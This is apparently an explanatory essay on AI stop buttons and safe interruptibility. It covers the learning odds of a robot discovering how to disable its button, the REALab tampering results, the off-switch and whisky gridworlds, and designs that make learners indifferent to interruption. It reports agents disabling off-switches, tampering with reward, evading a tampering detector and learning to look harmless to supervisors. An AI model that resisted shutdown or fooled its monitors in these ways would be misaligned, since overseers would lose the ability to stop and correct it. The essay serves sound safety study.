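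*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traced how three robot foundation models use the image and the instruction, by copying internal signals from one run into another and observing how the robot's movements changed. The signals from the image encoded the layout of the scene, and those from the noun in the instruction encoded which object to pick up. In a model that works like this, an instruction to stack blocks identifies the blocks as the objects to pick up, while a stop button is just part of the layout. The experiments covered only the start of each task, when all the objects were in view.

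Robots can even handle objects they cannot see. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested three vision-language-action models and three models that also predict how the scene will change, in about 196,000 simulated attempts. Under normal conditions, the models succeeded 92 to 99 percent of the time. When the testers covered some or all of the target object in the image, the models succeeded 81 to 93 percent of the time, probably because they had learned where objects usually are. Covering the gripper or its points of contact reduced success to between 16 and 72 percent. A changed background can also disrupt such models, according to earlier findings cited in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025).

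Another *LIBERO-VPro* test is closer to what disabling a button requires. It changed the scene so that the usual routine no longer worked, for example by closing a container that the robot had to open before putting something inside. Success fell to between 37 and 46 percent. A robot that disables its button before starting work also has to add a step in response to something it sees, and these models were bad at that even when the step was part of their task.

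But all six models had learned by copying demonstrations, so an object that played no part in the demonstrations didn't affect their training. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes a robot that learns from reward instead. It begins with a few visual features and adds more to tell apart situations it has been confusing. If such a robot kept losing reward when a person stood beside a red button, and its existing features didn't explain why, the button is the sort of feature it would add. The robot would have to be interrupted often enough during training for this pattern to stand out from the other reasons it loses reward.

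## Would a learning robot ever find this out?

Riedl and Harrison write that an agent interrupted during training will "eventually discover" by trial and error that disabling the button brings more reward. Their own agent trained for 10,000 trials, or 10 million steps. A computer can easily simulate that many steps in a grid world, but a physical robot taking one step per second, day and night, would need about 116 days.

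The button in the grid world was only two steps out of the agent's way. Riedl and Harrison report that learning about a more distant button takes "substantially longer". Suppose, for example, that an agent has settled into its job but still picks at random from six actions a tenth of the time. It then takes any particular action other than its preferred one about once in 60 steps. If disabling the button requires several such actions in a row, each extra action makes the average wait about 60 times longer.

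| Actions needed in a row | Average wait in steps | At one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 216,000 | 2.5 days |
| 4 | 13 million | 5 months |
| 5 | 778 million | 25 years |
| 6 | 47 billion | 1,500 years |

Designers often reduce exploration as training goes on. If this agent took a random action only 1 percent of the time, it would take about 4,100 years for four to occur in a row. An agent with unlimited time would therefore eventually learn to disable its stop button, but many real learners never would.

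Riedl and Harrison's agent had an easier search. It began with no preferences, so it probably wandered over much of the grid before it settled, and the remote control kept moving it away from the blue cell. The first success is also the hardest. Q-learning passes credit back one action at a time, so the first success raises the estimated value of only the last action, but the agent then needs one fewer lucky action to succeed again.

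A robot could discover by luck that disabling the button leads to more reward. It could also work this out by planning with a world model, or already know it from pretraining on human text and images.

### Fewer chances on a real robot

The grid world resets after every trial, so the button works again and the agent gets thousands of chances to disable it. *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the real world has no such reset. If a robot crushes its stop button, someone has to replace it and will probably ask how it broke. The robot may also end the experiment by breaking its gripper in the attempt.

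Robots also get far fewer attempts. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm with reward, using 128 attempts per task. Riedl and Harrison's agent had 78 times as many.

Presses are rarer too. An agent that never disabled the button would experience 500,000 presses over 10,000 trials with 50 presses each. A robot that someone stops once a day would need about 1,370 years to experience as many. It could learn from far fewer, but it would have to separate their effect from everything else that changes its reward. Suppose each stop takes 10 minutes out of an eight-hour day, which reduces the robot's output by about 2 percent, and its output varies by about 10 percent from day to day for other reasons. A robot that learned by comparing whole days would need about 200 days with a working button and 200 with a disabled one before the difference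 was clear.

The delay makes this harder to learn. If a robot disables its button in the morning and someone would have pressed it in the afternoon, the robot takes thousands of other actions in between, and any of them might appear to have caused the reward that followed.

### Simulations with someone to keep out

Steps take little time in simulation. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) ran about 100 million steps of a 3D world in eight hours. At that speed, 10 million steps take 48 minutes.

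But an agent can learn only about what the simulation contains. If nobody in a simulated workshop ever presses a stop button, the agent is like Riedl and Harrison's uninterrupted one, which left the button alone. Designers who want a robot to stack blocks have little reason to simulate an operator. They might add one to teach the robot to work safely around people, and what the robot learned about the button could then carry over to the real machine. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) shows that such transfer is possible, since practice with reward in simulation alone raised a model's average success on real arms from 17.5 to 38.5 percent.

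Two older experiments show what reward can teach an agent when the simulated world does contain something worth interfering with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world that DeepMind built to study tampering. Most simulations send reward to the agent through a channel it can't tamper with. In REALab, the distance between two movable blocks represents the reward, and the agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the reward for a single step, while moving the other falsifies it from then on.

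Uesato and colleagues had agents collect apples in this world. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a door was worth 10 and ended the run. An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of runs and collected an average of 1.0 points' worth of apples. It went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The same kind of agent, trained with a reward it couldn't alter, disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of runs and collected 14.8 points.

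They also tried to stop this with a neural network trained to recognise tampering. It penalised the agent and ended the run once it rated tampering more likely than not. The network detected every run in which a separate agent, which had learned without it, tampered. But with enough steps, an agent trained against the network found a method by trial and error that the designers hadn't anticipated. It turned back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of runs it tampered without triggering the network.

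However, tampering with the blocks is much easier to discover than disabling a stop button. A single accidental bump changes the reward at the next step, whereas disabling a button has no effect until someone tries to press it. The tampering agent's apparent returns were also roughly 300 times the normal ones.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is closer in this respect. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents in a space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching objects. For the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, the seekers couldn't move and neither team got any reward.

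After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to use this time to barricade doors and build forts from boxes, which they locked in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to ride on top of a box into the fort, using a quirk of the simulation.

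The hiders had discovered that blocking someone's way early in a game helps later, which is what a robot would have to learn about its operator. But 25 million games amount to 6 billion steps, or 190 years at one step per second. The hiders' problem was also easier than a robot's. Their whole reward depended on keeping the seekers from seeing them, and the seekers came looking in every game, whereas a block-stacking robot might lose 2 percent of its reward to an occasional press of the stop button. The agents also received the exact positions of the objects in view, so they didn't have to interpret camera images. Even so, when the researchers cut the amount of experience in each update to a quarter or an eighth, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps away.

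### Exploring from what a robot already does

Robot researchers now usually start with a vision-language-action model that has copied human demonstrations, rather than with random movements, and then use reward to improve it. In tests with simple rewards for finishing a task, *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning often learned nothing useful in a practical amount of time, but began to learn when a pretrained model guided it early on.

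Learning from demonstrations first makes useful tasks easier to learn but restricts what the robot tries. *SimpleVLA-RL* tested this on five simulated tasks with a reward only for success. A model with no demonstrations of the tasks never succeeded, so it got no reward and stayed at 0 percent. With 100 demonstrations per task, reward training raised average success from 7.3 to 25.4 percent, and with 1,000, from 28.2 to 50.4 percent. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) says that reward in such training refines a competent model's movements rather than discovering new ones, and its method is designed to keep the robot close to its original behaviour.

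Reward can still produce new behavior. In one *SimpleVLA-RL* task, every demonstration showed a robot grasping a can, lifting it and putting it down beside a pot. After training, the robot pushed the can there instead, because this was quicker and earned the same reward. But pushing a can is only a small change from reaching for it, and it earns a reward within seconds. Going to a door, shutting it and coming back to work would be a much larger change, which small random variations in the arm's movements would be very unlikely to produce.

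A robot is more likely to discover tampering by chance if each of its actions accomplishes more. Kumar and colleagues note that tampering that looks complicated may take only one choice for an agent that picks high-level actions and leaves the details to another controller. Suppose a robot chooses among 20 skills, such as "go to the door" and "shut the door", and picks one at random a tenth of the time. It will randomly pick those two in succession about once in 40,000 decisions, which takes less than five days if each skill lasts ten seconds. A robot that explored at the same rate but chose individual motor commands would almost never shut the door by chance.

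### Planning with a world model

A world model lets a robot compare the predicted results of pushing, grasping or opening something before it acts, as Wang, Wang and colleagues explain in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). The robot can then carry out only the action with the best predicted result.

Suppose a robot's training recordings include someone pressing the stop button and the arm standing still for ten minutes. Others show the robot shutting doors during other jobs, and people turning back at locked doors. None shows the robot shutting a door to avoid being stopped. A planner that had only learned to predict what happens in each kind of recording could still combine those predictions and work out that shutting the door would lead to more stacked blocks.

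An agent can learn very long sequences of actions inside a world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings and from practice inside its world model, without playing the game during training. The researchers suggest this approach for robots because training a half-trained machine in the real world is slow and often unsafe. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), planning with a world model can also find complex strategies that were not in any demonstration.

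Physical robots already plan this way over short distances. The world model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could control arms in two laboratories that weren't in the recordings. At each step, the planner searches for the sequence of movements whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal, makes the first movement and plans again. To pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, the robot needed three goal pictures in turn, with 4, 10 and 4 steps to reach them. In *CLAP* (2026), a model trained only on one-armed robots predicted a two-armed robot's movements well enough to plan with them.

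Planners like these are unlikely to learn that disabling a button improves their score. A plan of ten movements ends before a button press that comes later that day. A picture of a finished stack also doesn't show how long the stacking took, so a plan that avoids an interruption scores no better. Dreamer 4 also estimates the reward that will come after its imagined sequence ends, so its planning isn't limited to the length of that sequence. A robot with such an estimate, and with rewards that reflected lost time, could take a distant press into account.

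The recordings used to train the world model would also have to show what happens after an interruption. If they end whenever someone presses the button, the model can't learn that the robot loses time afterwards. Recordings of a robot keeping people from a button are probably even rarer, and world models are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) says that a fixed model fails most often in the situations a changed policy leads to. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that training may teach a robot to exploit the model's errors instead of learning what works in reality. A robot could therefore miss a real way to avoid being stopped, or learn a useless one, such as waving at the operator because its model wrongly predicts that this prevents a press. Some developers deal with such errors by adding the robot's new experience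 to the model's training, which would also correct the model's predictions about the button if the robot had tried to interfere with it.

### Knowledge that needs no trial

People have written a lot about emergency stops, locked doors and blocked corridors. A model pretrained on this writing can predict that a locked door will keep an operator from reaching a stop button, even if the model has never controlled a robot or been stopped. It doesn't need to discover this through a lucky action or learn it from a recording of someone pressing the button.

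Jiang and colleagues show how this kind of knowledge can direct a robot's exploration. They told a simulated robot to close a microwave, but it picked up a mug and got stuck. Randomly varying its movements mostly led to the same mistake. They then gave recordings of the failures to a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, and used it to generate new instructions. One was to push on the microwave door until it shut, and the robot succeeded without any change to its network. On another task, exploring through new instructions reached a success rate of 82 percent. Three ordinary ways of exploring had no success at any reported stage of training, and a fourth fell from 47 percent to 0. On a real arm, the method tripled the average success rate in under an hour.

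Their method has two features that matter for a stop button, though their tasks didn't include one. The reward depends only on whether the robot completes the original task, so any instruction that leads to success counts as good. The robot also learns to repeat the successful behaviour when given only the original instruction. Suppose some attempts fail because an operator presses the stop button, and the vision-language model, looking for the cause, suggests shutting the door first. If the robot finishes more often with the door shut, training will reward this, and the robot may start shutting the door when someone has only told it to stack blocks.

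Even a rare suggestion could be enough. If the model proposed shutting the door in one attempt out of 200, there would be a 47 percent chance of it doing so at least once in 128 attempts. Random exploration at the rates in the table would need months or years to produce a sequence of four or five unlikely actions. Jiang and colleagues' method can only use movements the robot can already make, but shutting a door is a common household task and may well be one of them.

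A robot can also learn in far fewer attempts by keeping a record of its experience. In *WB-RSI*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined a general-purpose AI model with a world model and a memory of earlier attempts. In simulation, the system completed 20 of 60 tasks without the memory and 51 with it after ten rounds of practice, with no change to any network. On a physical humanoid robot, the full system succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at five tasks, such as moving a box from the floor to a table.

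The memory records what the robot was doing when an attempt failed, and the planner rejects actions that match a recorded failure. If the system counted an operator's press as a failure, the robot might avoid whatever it had been doing at the time, much as Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot came to avoid going outside. The planner wouldn't produce the further idea of blocking the operator, because it evaluates actions by immediate progress, such as how high the robot has lifted a box. But when the planner finds no suitable action, the system queries the general-purpose model, which may have learned what a stop button does and so might suggest blocking the operator.

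Pretraining is now the most important route to this discovery, because it removes the need for millions of attempts. World models may become as important as they learn to predict further ahead. Blind trial and error is a serious possibility mainly in simulations that include an operator. For a robot controlled by a pretrained model, discovery is a much smaller obstacle than it was for Riedl and Harrison's agent. But knowing how to keep someone from a button doesn't give a robot a reason to do it. Trials with a robot dog have since tested whether a language model would act on such knowledge.

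## Can the learning rule make a robot indifferent to being stopped?

A robot that knows how to keep someone from its stop button still needs a reason to do so. A robot that learns from reward has one because its learning counts interruptions as lost reward. Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot, for example, came to prefer staying indoors because its learning treated the rainy-day shutdowns as part of the job of carrying boxes. They looked for a way to make a robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, without hiding the button or weakening the robot.

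### Replacing the robot's actions

Orseau and Armstrong's method overrides the robot's behaviour and leaves its observations unaltered. When someone presses the button, the robot stops following its own policy and follows an *interruption policy* written by its designers, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the edge". The learning algorithm then receives a record of the robot stopping or stepping back, as if it had done so under its own policy.

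The designers specify three things. The number *I*, between 0 and 1, depends on the situation. It might be 1 when a stop signal arrives or when the sensors detect a cliff edge, and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy is $\pi^{INT}$. The number $\theta_t$, also between 0 and 1, limits how reliably the override takes effect at time *t*. If the robot's own policy $\pi$ would take action *a* in state *s* with probability $\pi(a|s)$, the robot actually takes it with probability

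$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a|s) + \left(1-\theta_t I(s)\right)\pi(a|s)$$

When $\theta_t = 0.9$ and a stop signal is present, the robot follows the interruption policy on an average of nine steps out of ten and its own policy on the rest.

A learner is *safely interruptible* if some sequence of $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 lets its own policy become as good as the best policy for the task without interruptions. This must hold whatever triggers the overrides and whatever the robot does during them. The overrides may mislead the learner for a while, but the effect has to fade. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies from whatever situation the robot is in, because some mistakes can't be undone. They judge a robot with a broken arm against the best that a robot with a broken arm could do.

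All this matters only for a robot that is still learning when people begin to override it.

### Settling for less to avoid the override

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show what can go wrong. The agent has a discount factor of 0.5 and starts in state 1, where action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it there, while action *a* gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, *a* again gives a reward of 1, but an override may force the agent to take *b*, which gives 0 there. Nobody overrides the agent in state 1.

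Without overrides, always choosing *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always choosing *b* is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so *a* is better.

Now suppose that the override takes effect at least half the time in state 2. The first step still pays 1. The second pays at most 0.5 on average, which discounting halves to 0.25. Even if nobody interfered after that, the remaining steps would be worth only 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. The plan is therefore worth less than

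$$1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75$$

A learner that counts the overrides will choose *b* for 1.8. It then never enters state 2, so nobody overrides it again. If people stop using the override, the learner never finds out and keeps collecting 1.8 when it could have 2. By the usual standard it has done well, since no other policy would earn more under the overrides. Orseau and Armstrong argue that designers shouldn't want the policy that earns the most under interruption.

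### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning stores a separate value for each action in state 2. The value settles at 2 for *a* and at 1 for the forced action *b*. To calculate the value of arriving in state 2, Q-learning uses only the higher of the two, which is 2 however often people have forced the agent to take *b*. In state 1, action *a* is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and *b* is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The agent chooses *a*, as it would if nobody ever interfered. It has learned from the overrides only the correct fact that *b* is a poor choice in state 2.

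Sarsa has almost the same update rule, but in place of the highest entry it uses the entry for the action the agent carries out next:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

If people override the agent half the time in state 2, then $a_{t+1}$ is the forced action half the time. The value of *a* in state 1 is at most 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose *b*.

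Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by replacing only $a_{t+1}$ in the update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, which is an action the agent might have taken if nobody had interfered. They prove that this version, *Safe-Sarsa*, and Q-learning are both safely interruptible.

The proofs assume a finite world with bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Strictly, that rules out a button that stays broken, since the agent could never return to a state where the button works. This restriction doesn't matter in a simulation that resets after each run, but it matters more for a physical robot.

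### A button that sometimes has to fail

Because $\theta_t$ only rises towards 1, the robot sometimes ignores a stop signal. It has to do this to learn what would have happened without the override.

Suppose a robot can build a tower carefully for 10 points or quickly for 12. Half of its quick towers begin to wobble, and if it carries on, they fall and it gets only 2. Building quickly is worth 7 on average, so the robot should build carefully. But if the operator overrides the robot at every wobble, it never carries on, so the entry for carrying on keeps its starting value. Designers often start the entries high to encourage exploration. If this one starts at 20, building quickly appears to be worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 16, and the robot will keep building quickly.

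Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data wouldn't help, because only the successful quick towers would remain and building quickly would appear to be worth 12. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias.

Their proofs allow $\theta_t$ to rise with the number of visits to a state, as $1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, or with the total number of steps, as $1 - c/\log t$. With $c = 1$, the first schedule reaches 90 percent after 100 visits to a state and 99 percent after 10,000. The second reaches 90 percent after about 22,000 steps but takes 485 million to reach 95 percent. The robot also makes a new random draw at every step to decide whether the override applies, so at 90 percent, a ten-step override would run without a gap only 35 percent of the time.

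Nobody would want such a button on a robot working near a child. Riedl and Harrison also object that designers have to find a slow enough schedule by experiment, which limits the method's use.

The difficulty is smaller in practice than in the proofs, which have to cover an operator who interrupts at every opportunity. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues write in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that faster schedules may be usable in real applications. Langlois and Everitt later proved a similar result for Q-learning that needs no schedule, provided the learner still tries everything infinitely often. If the operator lets some wobbles pass, the robot can learn from those, and the button can work every time someone presses it. A robot using Q-learning can also learn from behaviour other than its own, so it could find out in simulation what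 happens when a tower falls.

### An ideal agent that doesn't resist

Omohundro and Bostrom worried about agents far more capable than a Q-learner. Orseau and Armstrong answered with a theorem about an ideal agent that no computer could run. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had designed it to learn to behave well in every deterministic world that a computer program could generate. (AIXI, the better-known ideal, is a poor candidate, because without extra exploration it may never learn to behave optimally.)

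The agent goes through a fixed list of all such worlds, picks the first one that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best plan for that world. Now and then it acts at random for a while, which can reveal that it has picked the wrong one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this agent is safely interruptible in a weak sense. The average amount by which its own policy falls short of the best one tends to zero, although it may still do badly for stretches.

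The theorem is less surprising given that the agent's models predict what follows from the actions it carries out. During an override, it carries out different actions from the ones it chose, and the correct model still predicts how the world responds. The agent then plans its next steps assuming it will carry them out as chosen, so no plan includes the loss from a future override.

Orseau and Armstrong had to make the agent explore more often than in the original design. Without this change, $\theta_t$ could rise only as $1 - 1/\log\log t$, which they call "unsatisfyingly slow". At that rate, $\theta_t$ would reach 90 percent only after a number of steps more than 9,500 digits long, compared with about 22,000 steps with the change.

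This agent is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently capable learner will resist being switched off. The argument for that claim doesn't apply because the agent maximises the reward it would receive if nobody interfered, rather than the reward it will actually receive. Designers have to build it that way on purpose.

### The off-switch world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on agents that use neural networks instead of tables. In its off-switch world, an agent in a warehouse walks along a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Half the time, one tile in the corridor interrupts the agent and holds it there until the run ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruptions.

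The code for these worlds, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, includes sample runs with their scores. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, or −100 if the tile interrupts the agent. The detour by way of the button takes 12 steps and always earns 38. The expected return of the direct route is

$$0.5 \times 42 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -29$$

so disabling the interruptions gains 67 points on average. It would still pay if the tile interrupted the agent in only 3 percent of runs.

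Leike and colleagues trained A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, and Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, for a million steps each. A2C learned to disable the interruptions, while Rainbow ignored them and left the button alone, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem predicts.

But Rainbow did this only after a small change to the program. When the tile interrupts an agent that is trying to move left, it replaces the move with "up", which leaves the agent where it is. Leike and colleagues had to make Rainbow learn from the action it carried out ("up") instead of the action it chose ("left"). This teaches Rainbow that going up from the tile leads nowhere, which is true and doesn't matter. If it had learned from "left", it would have learned that the way to the goal is blocked in half of all runs, giving it the same reason as A2C to visit the button.

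They also switched off a standard part of Rainbow that adds up rewards over several steps before each update, because it makes the learner partly on-policy. An engineer who used standard Rainbow might therefore get an agent that takes interruptions into account.

Another of their worlds shows a drawback of this indifference. An agent on its way to a piece of gold worth 50 points passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks the whisky, 90 percent of its later actions are random, and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the state after drinking as if it could still carry out the best actions. When Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's update rule with Sarsa's, the agent learned to walk around the flask. A robot that learned the way Rainbow does would likewise fail to learn that a certain movement damages its motors, if the only effect of the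 damage is that the motors stop following its commands.

### What each method settles on

Leike and colleagues explained their results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt showed in 2021 that whether a learner disables its button depends on the kind of policy its method settles on after enough training, and that the on-policy/off-policy distinction doesn't predict which learners will do so. They tested four methods on the off-switch world and a simplified whisky world, including two versions of Sarsa and evolution strategies. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the same repair as Safe-Sarsa, and "empirical Sarsa" is ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies vary whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward.

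| Method | Type | What it settles on | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | The best policy if every chosen action went through | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | The same | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Choices that allow for later overrides but not for one right now | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | The policy that actually earns the most | Yes | No |

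Three of the four methods are on-policy, and one of those three leaves the switch alone. The theory describes the behavior each method eventually settles on, but a particular run may not reach it. Some virtual Sarsa runs in the off-switch world still alternated between the two strategies late in training, probably because Langlois and Everitt kept the learning rate fixed.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways for a learner to avoid overrides. It can change its surroundings, for example by disabling a switch, or change its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to intervene. Evolution strategies can learn both, while empirical Sarsa can learn only to change its surroundings. As an example of the trouble this can cause, they cite earlier work in which an agent learned to fool a neural network that was supposed to block its dangerous actions.

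Their experiment with a hidden supervisor separates these cases. Only evolution strategies behaved well in the supervisor's simulation and exploited the reward function's flaw in the real task, for a reward of 3. Empirical Sarsa chose to stay in the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task but exploited the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them and they received −3.

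Langlois and Everitt argue that the learners that keep getting caught may be the best ones to have, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious. Indifference therefore has a benefit besides keeping the robot from disabling its button, since a robot that doesn't learn from being stopped also doesn't learn to look harmless.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, such as REINFORCE, can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's findings are discouraging for methods that judge a policy only by its total reward, since that total reflects any reward lost to interruptions. Leike and colleagues write that on-policy methods, which they say include policy gradients, can sometimes be fixed with a simple modification. But a designer can't assume that every method has an equivalent of the one-symbol repair for Sarsa.

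### Why Riedl's agent disabled its button

Riedl and Harrison trained a Q-learning agent under interruption, and it learned to disable its stop button. Orseau and Armstrong had proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of interruption.

Suppose the agent is in the blue cell and chooses to stay, but the remote control moves it one cell to the left. If the program records "moved left", the entry for moving left settles at −1 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 989, where 0.99 is the discount factor. This value is correct whether a person or the agent made the move. The entry for staying remains at 1,000, while disabling the button first is worth only about 978, so the agent goes straight to work.

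If the program instead records "stayed", staying in the blue cell sometimes moves the agent out and loses it reward. The entry for staying falls towards 566, the value of working with a live button, so disabling the button first, at 978 points, looks much better.

In Riedl and Harrison's program, a press almost certainly changes what the world does to the agent and what reward the agent gets, instead of overriding the agent's actions. They describe a press as remote control, which sounds like an override, and they don't specify which action the update credits. But a Q-learner that credited the forced moves would have had no reason to disable the button, and theirs disabled it. They also call a press "a stochastic state change", meaning a random event in the world. Q-learning takes such changes into account, as it should, because a robot has to learn about slippery floors and closed doors,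 and the update rule treats a person with a remote control the same way.

So whether a Q-learning robot comes to value a broken button can depend on the single line of code that records its actions. A programmer could easily get this line wrong without noticing, because recording the action that the policy chose is an obvious thing to do. Leike and colleagues had to change their own program to avoid doing this.

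Many real stops can't be overrides, whatever the program records, because an override makes the robot do something it could have done by itself. If a person picks up the warehouse robot and carries it inside, the robot may correctly record that it did nothing, but it will then learn that doing nothing outdoors sometimes leads to being indoors. If pressing the button ends the run and the program counts everything afterwards as zero, all the reward that the robot missed counts against the last action before the press. In both cases the loss from being stopped enters the table, and the theorem no longer applies.

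### When people stop a different robot

El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the theory to several learners at once. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, each rewarded for arriving quickly and penalised for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never interferes. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to drive too close, because it loses less reward from the small penalty than from Adam's braking. When there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do it safely, even though his brakes work, because the cars have learned to keep him from using them.

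This can happen even if each car uses a learning rule that is safe for a single learner. Adam's override replaces the actions of his own car. For Bob's car, the override is a change in the world, like a button press in Riedl and Harrison's grid, and a Q-learner takes that change into account.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem goes away if every learner observes what all the others do and uses a suitable update rule, such as Q-learning's. Bob's car can then attribute the slow driving to Adam's braking. Learners that see only their own actions can fail even in a game with a single state. They can be made safe if they detect each other's interruptions and exclude the affected observations from their training.

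El Mhamdi and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee than Orseau and Armstrong. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so their guarantee requires only that interruptions don't change how the values update. Interruptions can still make some situations more common than others, which can push the group towards one of several possible stable patterns of behaviour.

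### What indifference leaves out

A safely interruptible robot has learned no reason either to disable its button or to protect it. If the quickest route to the blocks runs over the cable, the best policy without interruptions may be to drive over it. Orseau and Armstrong stress that *I* and $\theta_t$ describe how likely the robot is to obey once the signal has arrived, not how likely someone is to press the button. The theorems therefore assume that the signal arrives. A robot that is indifferent to interruptions can still shut the operator out when it closes the workshop door to keep out dust.

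The robot also learns nothing from being stopped. If its reward counts only blocks and it reaches past a child to get one, the operator can stop it a hundred times and it will reach past the child again. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, in which case the robot has nothing to learn from being stopped. Riedl and Harrison want a stop button partly because the reward function may be wrong. If it is wrong, the operator would have to correct it as well as press the button.

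Orseau and Armstrong also discuss stops that people announce in advance, such as an hour of downtime every night at 2 a.m. A robot that plans as if nobody will interrupt it may be carrying a pot of hot soup across the kitchen at 1:59. Its owners would want it to prepare for the stop by putting the soup down, without trying to prevent the stop. Orseau and Armstrong write that this may need a completely different solution. Stops that cut the power or move the robot by hand may also need one. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving a robot extra reward to make up for what it loses to an interruption, and Riedl and Harrison proposed letting it keep working in a simulation.

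## Could the robot be kept from noticing that it was stopped?

Riedl and Harrison change what reaches the learner and leave the learning rule as it is. When someone presses their modified button, software inside the robot disconnects the learner from the body. The learner's camera images, depth readings and positions now come from a simulation of the workplace, and its motor commands go to a simulated robot, which carries on stacking blocks and collecting points. The real body halts, and the operator can steer it away from the child. Orseau and Armstrong proposed the reverse, an override that changes the robot's actions instead of its observations.

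Because the robot keeps receiving points during a stop, its table records no loss, and going to the button would only waste steps. Switching off learning during a stop wouldn't always prevent the loss. Riedl and Harrison argue that if this amounts to ending the trial early, the robot still finishes with less reward.

### Getting back to work

By the time the operator releases the button, the robot's real body may be across the room from its simulated position. If the learner got its real sensors back immediately, it would have to return to the blocks without earning any reward, and that loss would enter its table.

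Riedl and Harrison therefore bring the robot back in two phases. In the first, the software copies the learner. The copy controls the real body, with learning and exploration switched off, and brings it back to the task. The original stays in the simulation, where it continues to earn reward and learn. The second phase begins when the copy reaches a state that gives the highest single reward the robot has ever received. The software then deletes the copy and reconnects the original to the body.

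The return has to wait for the highest reward because Q-learning passes values backwards. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the blue cell was worth 1,000 and a place two steps away was worth about 978. If the learner went straight from the simulated blue cell to that place, the step would look worth 10 + 0.99 × 978, or about 978. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner's stored value for staying would fall by about 2 points. Repeated drops could eventually make disabling the button look better.

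Riedl and Harrison tested the method in their grid world, with someone pressing the button during training. With the full method, the agent registered 9,967 points in a trial, as many as an agent that nobody interrupts, and it left the button alone. Its body spent 263 of the 1,000 steps under remote control or on the way back. The trial would have been worth only about 7,070 points if the score had been based on where the body was. The method doesn't recover the lost work or reflect it in the agent's score, so the designers would have to measure the robot's output some other way.

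They also tried the simulation without the two-phase return. This agent registered 9,758 points, so it spent 19 more steps away from the blue cell than with the full method. An agent without the simulation lost 392 steps to button presses, and the simulation alone hid about 95 percent of that loss. But disabling the button takes only two extra steps, so this agent still had a reason to do it. It did not learn this in 10,000 trials.

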